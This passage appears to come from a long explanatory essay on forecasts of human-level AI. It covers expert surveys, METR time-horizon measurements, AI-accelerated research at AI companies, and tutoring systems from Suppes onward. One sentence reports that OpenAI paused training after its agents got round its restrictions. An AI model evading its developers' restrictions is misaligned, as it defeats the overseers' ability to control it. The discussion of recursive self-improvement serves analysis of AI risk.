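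The way AI Impacts asks for the three points has a smaller effect. AI Impacts gives some respondents fixed probabilities and asks for the years, and gives others fixed numbers of years and asks for the probabilities (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). People who name probabilities tend to give later dates. Someone asked for the year with a 50% chance has to pick a year, and may pick one within their lifetime, while someone asked for the chance within twenty years can give a low answer such as 10%.

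The trend is more trustworthy than any of the dates. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for tasks moved 18 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 66 years earlier. AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical, so changes in wording can't explain these shifts.

### Which tasks and jobs researchers expected first

AI Impacts also asks about individual tasks and occupations. In 2016 the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026, at driving a truck by 2027, at retail sales by 2031, at writing a bestselling book by 2049 and at surgery by 2053. The respondents put the job of AI researcher decades after surgery.

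AI researchers' forecasts about their own job seem to have been badly wrong. In November 2026 METR reported that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and speeding up researchers isn't the same as replacing them. Still, AI models appear to be contributing a great deal to AI research and much less to surgery.

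In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to do 35 of the 39 tasks on that year's list within ten years. They thought AI had at least a 50% chance of doing some of these by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's own work. *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides from the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, identifies truck driving as the only task whose predicted date had moved noticeably later.

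Teaching was not on the list, nor is it one of the four occupations that AI Impacts asks about. None of the separate tasks involves getting another person to learn something. The closest are probably writing a good school essay and explaining one's own moves in a game. A tutor needs to explain things, but writing a good essay is very different from teaching a pupil to write one. These surveys therefore can't show whether researchers expected teaching to be automated early, around the same time as essay writing, or late, around the same time as surgery.

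Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about the share of paid human tasks that machines could do, instead of particular jobs. Their respondents thought in 2018 that machines could already do 21.5% of these tasks and would manage 40% in five years and 60% in ten. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of tasks by 2043 and 99% of tasks by 2068. They expected the step from 90% to 99% to take 25 years, as long as the step from 21.5% to 90%. The researchers did not ask whether teaching is mostly among the first 90% of tasks, but if it is, a gap of decades between good AI teachers and human-level AI fits these answers.

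### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, more recently than any AI Impacts survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Without the condition, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so their unconditional median must be later than 2050. (This treats the panel's two medians as if one person had given both, so it is only approximate.)

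Some of the panel's other questions also ask members to predict what fellow panelists will say, because nobody can look up whether AI progress has been "rapid". The institute first presented one result as the probability of a rapid scenario. After a blogger called titotal objected, it reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose that scenario as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. These are very different claims, because an expert might be sure both that about a quarter of her colleagues will choose the rapid scenario and that they will be wrong.

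On Metaculus, where anyone can forecast, the dates are much earlier. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The "first general AI system" must, among other things, be able to assemble a model car from its instructions, while "weakly general AI" needs no robot. Neither definition requires a system to outperform nine in ten professionals, which is probably one reason why the Metaculus dates are so much earlier than the panel's. Another is that people choose to forecast on Metaculus because the subject interests them.

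The news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian press report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the researchers, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. These percentages are only rough because the sample was so small.

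Of the same researchers, 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought it was already here or at most five years away, at least 18% must have held both views. Russell also thinks breakthroughs are missing, but he treated this as a reason to expect a long wait, which a fair number of researchers evidently no longer do.

All these forecasts came before METR's November report and before Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his forecast of an intelligence explosion back to 2027. The 2024 survey is the most out of date, because its answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

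### How earlier forecasts turned out

Two of the field's founders made the best-known failed predictions. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, even though chess has fixed rules and a clear winner.

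Later predictions were more cautious, but not obviously better. *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to matter to the forecaster's audience but far enough away that nobody will check for a long time. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like those that had already failed. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports that the philosopher Émile Torres has cited research from 2012, apparently this study, to argue that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record".

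Until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts that can be proved wrong are those whose dates have already passed. If someone predicted in 1967 that it would take until 2060, we can't yet judge whether they were right. A list of failed predictions from that period will therefore include only optimists, however many pessimists there were.

Forecasts of single tasks are easier to judge. The 2016 forecast for translation was roughly right, and the one for essays was about three years too late, since GPT-4 could write a good school essay in 2023. The respondents did much worse on mathematics, where they were about 25 years too late. They expected it to take until around 2050 for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for American and Canadian undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of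 120 on the 2024 exam, well above the best human score.

Progress on physical tasks has been slower. The 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none could by then. Companies now run self-driving trucks on a limited number of routes, but machines would have to improve very quickly to outperform truck drivers generally by 2027.

More recent forecasts about mathematics and programming were again too pessimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI did so in July 2025. In a later survey by the institute, the median expert predicted that the best system would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and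 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Perhaps the largest miss concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, reports that in the institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof holds up, it came 14 years before the deadline that many of the experts doubted AI would meet.

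### Whether AI researchers are the right people to ask

Someone who builds AI systems isn't necessarily good at predicting when others will build better ones. A researcher may know one technique very well and have little idea how fast investment will grow or how much difference that growth will make. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are not experts in forecasting. The effects of question wording support this warning, because people with a settled view of when machines will outperform humans shouldn't change it by half a century when a question mentions occupations.

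But people who specialise in forecasting have not done clearly better. Across four AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, while experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters may have relied on the usual rule that things change slowly, which works for most subjects but failed here. By 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on at least one question. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

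Expecting human-level AI soon doesn't seem to make people better at short-term forecasts either. Between November 2024 and January 2025, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

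Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive differ partly because people who agree about next year's benchmark scores can disagree about what the scores mean. This is largely where Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, differs from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. If Erdil is right that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, his date could be right even if his predictions about scores are wrong.

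There is a decent argument for moving all the survey dates earlier to correct for the recent misses. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way she will change her mind, because if she knew she would soon give an earlier date, she should give it now. AI Impacts' date for "every task" has moved earlier in every round, which suggests that researchers have been reacting too little to new evidence and that their next date will be earlier again. This pattern is only suggestive, because there have been just three revisions, one of them tiny, and each round reached different people.

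Recent forecasting errors can also look more one-sided than they are, because underestimates show up first when progress is fast. A forecast that AI will reach a milestone in 2030 is shown to be too pessimistic as soon as a system reaches it, perhaps in 2025, but it can't be shown to be too optimistic until 2030. AI Digest avoided this problem by giving every question the same deadline.

Forecast errors also differ by subject. Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and a system can practise as much as its developers want. They were about right, or too optimistic, about laundry and truck driving. A correction based on the Putnam exam is therefore reasonable if human-level AI is defined as covering only intellectual work, but much less convincing for AI Impacts' "every task", which also includes physical work such as wiring and surgery.

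## The case for human-level AI within years

Some forecasters rely more on measurements of what AI systems can do than on expert opinion. They extend the trend and get dates before 2030. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every few months for several years. AI companies now use that ability to do AI research, so each generation of systems should help produce the next one sooner. If both trends continue, AI could match people at most intellectual work within a few years. Nobody would need to know in advance which breakthroughs were missing, because AI systems would help find them.

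### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it is hard to judge from a benchmark score of 70% what a system could do at work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers.

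METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the task with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It averages the times of those who succeed. Then it runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

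Here $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon (the value of $t$ at which that chance is one half), and $b$ sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

A 50% horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on an early version of the test. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is measured by how long people take, and AI agents usually finish much faster when they succeed. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

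Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the main results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025 on the newer version of the test. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours.

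The recent values are very imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks. The human times are also weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most here. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

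### Extending the trend to a month of work

In a 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated about four months. These figures differ largely because they cover different periods, though METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

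The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, gives a rough check on the doubling time. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is sceptical of the short forecasts, notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the index rises 14 points a year, which implies that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. The conversion comes from models that METR had already tested, so this isn't independent confirmation.

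A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4$$

This takes roughly 14 months if the doubling time is four months, and about two years if it is seven. The table also includes METR's fastest estimate and two harder targets. The dates for 80% success start from four hours, Naam's figure for Mythos Preview.

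| Doubling time | Working month, 50% success | Working year, 50% success | Working month, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | late 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | mid-2028 | around the end of 2027 |
| 7 months | early 2028 | spring 2030 | spring 2029 |

A change in the trend is a larger risk to the extrapolation than uncertainty about the starting point. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, which is more than the whole extrapolation to a working month. At four months per doubling, that is a difference of only 15 months.

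On 20 November 2026, METR published its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Why a month-long task is not human-level AI

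A model fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon, and an employee with that record wouldn't keep her job for long. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older test, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Fitting METR's curve to those two points gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That number is only a rough extrapolation, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. But it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliability, which is also Gary Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

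METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. If so, the need for higher reliability would delay human-level AI but not prevent it.

The tasks are also tidier than real jobs. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that they involve no other agents and rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and that mistakes seldom have consequences. METR makes much the same point, comparing its two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knows the project would often be much quicker. When METR judged the AI's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

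METR's November tasks show a related weakness. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. Choosing a research direction is hard to train this way, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

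Software is also only one kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Teaching a class of thirty children for a year is also a long task, but it has no automatic score, so a working-year horizon in software would be weak evidence that a machine could do it.

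### How much of AI research AI already does

The case for short timelines doesn't require AI to be good at everything straight away, because AI that becomes good enough at AI research could help fix its own weaknesses. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' own reports.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. These figures are self-reported, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the improvement may not come from better models.

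Two months earlier, *Research acceleration* (2026) said that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Since OpenAI's agents still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when left alone, the system must rely heavily on that direction.

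Naam thinks OpenAI's figures undermine the short forecasts. He calculates that, after allowing for badly specified assignments, agents at OpenAI are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that the task length agents could handle with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

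That claim is surprising, given that success rates roughly doubled or better in seven months. A rough calculation suggests how both can be true. If we treat OpenAI's two ranges as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit METR's curve to them, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17, a rate that would double it every year and a half. On these numbers, agents became much better at tasks they used to fail but barely more reliable on short ones.

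The 80% horizon would have to double about nine times to grow from 17 minutes to a working month. That would take about three years at four months a doubling, but about fourteen years at the slower pace. Two data points are far too few for a forecast, and the mix of tasks was changing. Even so, anyone who expects AI to replace researchers within years is assuming that the 80% horizon will start growing as fast as the 50% one.

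In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

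METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence, because METR chose its own methods and saw internal data. It also addresses a more useful question, how fast the models are improving. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That fits METR's overall estimate that the pace has roughly doubled, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) doesn't explain the change, and it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

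There are good reasons to doubt that the true figure is two. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's redactions also keep outsiders from checking the attribution to AI.

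Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI doubles its pace, letting it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so the August finding is now weak evidence against the short forecasts.

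### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

A single doubling of speed would bring human-level AI closer, but wouldn't by itself bring it within a year or two. The most dramatic forecasts depend on the acceleration compounding. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the Anthropic report, explains how this could happen in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Anthropic's models improve because it trains them with more computing power and because its researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Suppose that better methods used to supply a share $s$ of the growth, and that computing power keeps growing as before. To double the total pace, methods must then improve $k$ times as fast, where

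$$s k + (1 - s) = 2, \quad \text{so} \quad k = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

The value of $k$ is 3 if methods supplied half of the growth and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so two to three times as much progress needs four to nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times as much work. She thinks AI may be letting each researcher do ten days' work in a day. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about twelve times. METR regards those polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed isn't the same as the whole company's.

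If better models make researchers faster still, the next models will arrive even sooner. Cotra's simple extrapolation of this process gives superintelligence within a year. She calls it naive, but considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

The same reasoning can imply a slowdown, because good ideas become harder to find. If each improvement lets researchers work 40% faster but makes the next improvement take 60% more work, each step takes 14% longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI is helping more all the time. If the two percentages are swapped, each step takes 12% less time than the one before. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured that well.

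METR tried a small version of the problem in July, using a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors put in roughly $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and the best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Contributors had already made the training 33 times faster, so easy improvements were scarce. The result suggests a weak feedback loop, at least for models working alone on a problem that people have already studied closely. But the test predates the newest models, and most of the help at Anthropic comes from AI working alongside people.

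OpenAI's overall progress also shows little sign of compounding. Its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index, compared with Epoch AI's general estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only about 17% faster, even though the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October. If AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it is odd that it sped up OpenAI so little.

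Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR can answer part of this, because it ruled out faster growth in training compute and saw unreleased models that outsiders can't include in their charts. But computing power for experiments is a separate input, and the public report doesn't establish how much that contributed.

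METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in its conclusion. People also still seem to supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named in pretraining GPT-6 Astra, but some described working out ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

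### The forecasts and what each one predicts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has AI surpassing the best human programmers in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo later expected slower progress but has recently returned to 2027. The scenario is well ahead of everyday work in the length of tasks AI can complete, by a factor of more than a hundred according to Naam. But it may have been too cautious about the speed of research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that a doubled pace of research in October 2026 is several months ahead of the scenario.

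OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a target, and the company can influence both the date and the standard for success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* forecasts that if the trend in time horizons holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. This forecast is close to the extrapolation above and has all the same limits, including the 50% success rate.

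In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*). If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and the year passes without such a system, his estimates imply a 43% chance of one in 2028 (0.3 ÷ 0.7).

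None of these is quite a forecast of human-level AI. A system could design its successor and still be unable to run a hospital ward or keep a class of fourteen-year-olds working. The forecasters expect the remaining abilities to follow quickly, because thousands of AI systems could do research on them without rest. Whether that happens depends partly on the bottleneck Tadepalli describes, the lack of data from other fields. The surveys with medians in the 2040s also cover physical work, so they don't necessarily contradict these forecasts.

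People who know the field well have also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 15% to 30% in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is even roughly right about Anthropic, his forecast was too low for that company.

### How the 2026 pauses affect the dates

Extrapolation assumes that companies will keep building at the same rate or faster, but in 2026 they sometimes chose to slow down. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month. In late September it announced a pause in training its most capable models after agents had got round its restrictions, then shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

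A complete pause in AI progress delays a forecast date by about the length of the pause. If all progress stopped for two months, a horizon that doubles every four months would be 29% shorter than on the old trend, and it would reach a working month in summer 2027 instead of spring. The pauses of 2026 probably delayed progress by less than that. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, less than eight weeks after announcing the September pause, and its median researcher's use of AI agents rose by 62% between September and October. METR measured the doubled pace at Anthropic over a period that included Anthropic's own pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was calling for the industry to slow down while METR's researchers were still at work.

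A longer slowdown would matter much more, and it probably becomes more likely as AI becomes more capable, since dangerous capabilities prompted the pauses. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. Her overall chance is 45% (0.6 × 0.75).

The chance of such a slowdown is hard to estimate. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz reports that in November OpenAI published figures on how its pretraining had improved over time and proposed that companies use them to pace development. A shared measure would make a coordinated slowdown easier to check, but companies would still have to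 agree on a maximum pace.

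## The case that capable teaching systems come first

None of these forecasts is about teaching, but a system that can do any intellectual task can teach algebra, so machines will be able to teach algebra by the time human-level AI arrives, if not sooner. Russell expected machines to teach well *long before* then. In 2019 he thought superintelligent AI was eighty years away, so his view implied a gap of decades.

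### The argument in premises

Russell never sets the argument out in one place. In *How Might AI Progress in the Future?*, he describes tutoring software and then, several pages later, explains why he expects superhuman systems in single fields before a general one. He doesn't connect the two passages. Together they suggest roughly this argument:

1. Machines overtake people in one field after another, not in every field at once.
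2. To teach a school subject, a machine needs to know the subject, keep track of what the pupil knows, and talk with the pupil about it.
3. Machines can do all of this well enough to teach long before they can do everything that people do with their intellects.

If these premises are true, capable teaching systems will arrive well before human-level AI.

Chess is good evidence for premise 1. In 1994 Russell and Peter Norvig, his textbook co-author, charted the ratings of the best chess programs. The ratings had risen in an almost straight line from 1400 in 1965, and if the line continued, a computer would beat Garry Kasparov, who was rated 2805, in 1997. A computer did beat him that year, and it could only play chess. Russell expects "partially superintelligent" systems to follow in general knowledge, biomedical research, robotics and corporate planning. He doesn't list teaching, though his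 list is only a set of examples. Some field has to come last, and premise 1 gives no reason to think teaching won't be last.

Premise 2 supplies a reason, because a school subject is limited. Russell thought a household assistant would need models of nearly every kind of event in daily life, and a robot butler would need to be almost as general as human-level AI. A fractions tutor mostly needs to know about fractions. The curriculum changes slowly and is much the same for millions of children, so a developer can spend a lot on a course and spread the cost over many pupils. Russell makes this point about health, education and personal finance.

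Premise 3 determines the size of the gap. In the earlier made-up example, the four breakthroughs that human-level AI needs take about 42 years on average if researchers work on them at the same time. A tutor that needs only one of them arrives after 20 years on average, or 22 years earlier. If the breakthroughs have to come one after another, the gap could be as long as 60 years, but only if the one the tutor needs comes first.

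That breakthrough would presumably be language, which Russell also counted among the advances still needed for human-level AI. The argument is therefore strongest if it is much easier to build a machine that can talk about fractions than one that can talk about any subject.

Mistakes also matter less in teaching than in some other narrow tasks. Self-driving cars have taken decades partly because a single mistake can kill someone. Russell explains that they also can't hand control back to the driver when they meet a situation they can't handle, because by then the driver has stopped paying attention. A tutor's mistake usually wastes a few minutes, and a pupil who is stuck can wait for the teacher, so a tutoring system can be useful while it is still fairly bad.

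### Suppes and the computer Aristotle

People expected capable teaching machines long before Russell did. Patrick Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford, set up a laboratory there in 1963 with IBM's help to teach young children mathematics by computer, according to Pacific Standard's *The Intellectual Father of Personalized Education*. Three years later, in *The Uses of Computers in Education*, he predicted that "in a few more years" millions of schoolchildren would have a personal tutor "as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle".

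His working system was much simpler. Each classroom in a school near Stanford had a teletype, an electric typewriter connected by telephone line to the university's computer. A child typed her name and got about twenty arithmetic exercises, which took five to ten minutes. If she answered wrongly or took longer than ten seconds, the machine repeated the question. After a second failure, it printed the answer and then the question again. The exercises had five levels of difficulty. A child who got more than 80% right moved up a level the next day, and one who got less than 60% moved down. Suppes admitted he had chosen these numbers by intuition.

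In one six-day test, the children's share of right answers rose from 53% to over 90%, and their average time for a set of exercises fell from 630 seconds to 279. Suppes reported no comparison group, so the results don't show whether the children would have improved as much with the same practice on paper.

Suppes called this "drill and practice". He was also building "tutorial" programs, which took over the main work of teaching a topic. One taught first-graders words such as "top" and "last". The fastest children got through such material five to ten times as quickly as the slowest. If a child had tried every version of a lesson and still couldn't do it, the computer called a human teacher. Another program taught logic and accepted any valid proof, including ones the programmers hadn't thought of.

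A computer Aristotle would have needed something more advanced, which Suppes called a "dialogue" system. Computers couldn't yet work out exactly what a pupil was asking, or recognise young children's speech. They needed speech recognition because a six-year-old can ask a complicated question aloud but can't type it. In 2019 Russell gave much the same explanation for the slow progress of tutoring software. He thought recent advances in speech recognition had largely solved the speech problem, since tutors could now talk with children who couldn't yet read.

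Cost was another obstacle. In *Computer-Assisted Instruction*, a 1968 conference talk, Suppes (1969) put the price of four to eight minutes of daily drill and practice at $50 per pupil per year, a tenth of the average $500 that American schools spent on each pupil's entire instruction. He hoped to halve the price within a decade, but on his "more pessimistic days" he wondered if widespread use would have to wait until well into the twenty-first century. He noted that some 800 years had passed between the first serious block printing in China and the general use of books in Western schools.

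By then over 2,000 students a day were using his programs, some of them in Kentucky and Mississippi. The results were mixed. Stanford students who learned Russian from a computer instead of in class did significantly better in the first term's exams, and fewer of them dropped out, but the computer group had only about thirty students. First-graders who learned mathematics by computer did not do significantly better overall than a comparison group, but in the two classes with the lowest IQ scores, the computer group did much better. The drill programs' effects varied with how much effort the school and its teachers put into mathematics.

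Suppes also lacked a theory of what to teach next. He calculated that the concepts of primary-school mathematics could be taught in more than $10^{100}$ different orders, and he had little except teachers' intuition to choose between them. A teacher on his project remarked that the real problem was getting the computer to ask good questions, not to answer them. In *Instructional Computers*, Suppes (1992) still listed a theory of instruction among the unsolved problems, along with computers that could listen and use a large store of knowledge. He now expected primary-school pupils to spend at most 20% to 30% of their time at a computer.

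Russell's 2019 diagnosis doesn't include this last problem, which may be the hardest. Aristotle could presumably have known everything about a subject and spoken beautifully without knowing which question would help a particular child.

### The parts of an intelligent tutoring system

Suppes's drill program knew only whether an answer was right. From the 1970s onwards, researchers built systems that could follow a pupil's reasoning. These usually have four parts:

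- The *domain model* contains the knowledge that the system teaches, in a form it can use to solve problems itself.
- The *student model* is a running estimate of what the pupil knows.
- The *teaching model* decides what to do next, such as give a hint or set an easier problem.
- The *interface* shows the problem and lets the pupil enter her work.

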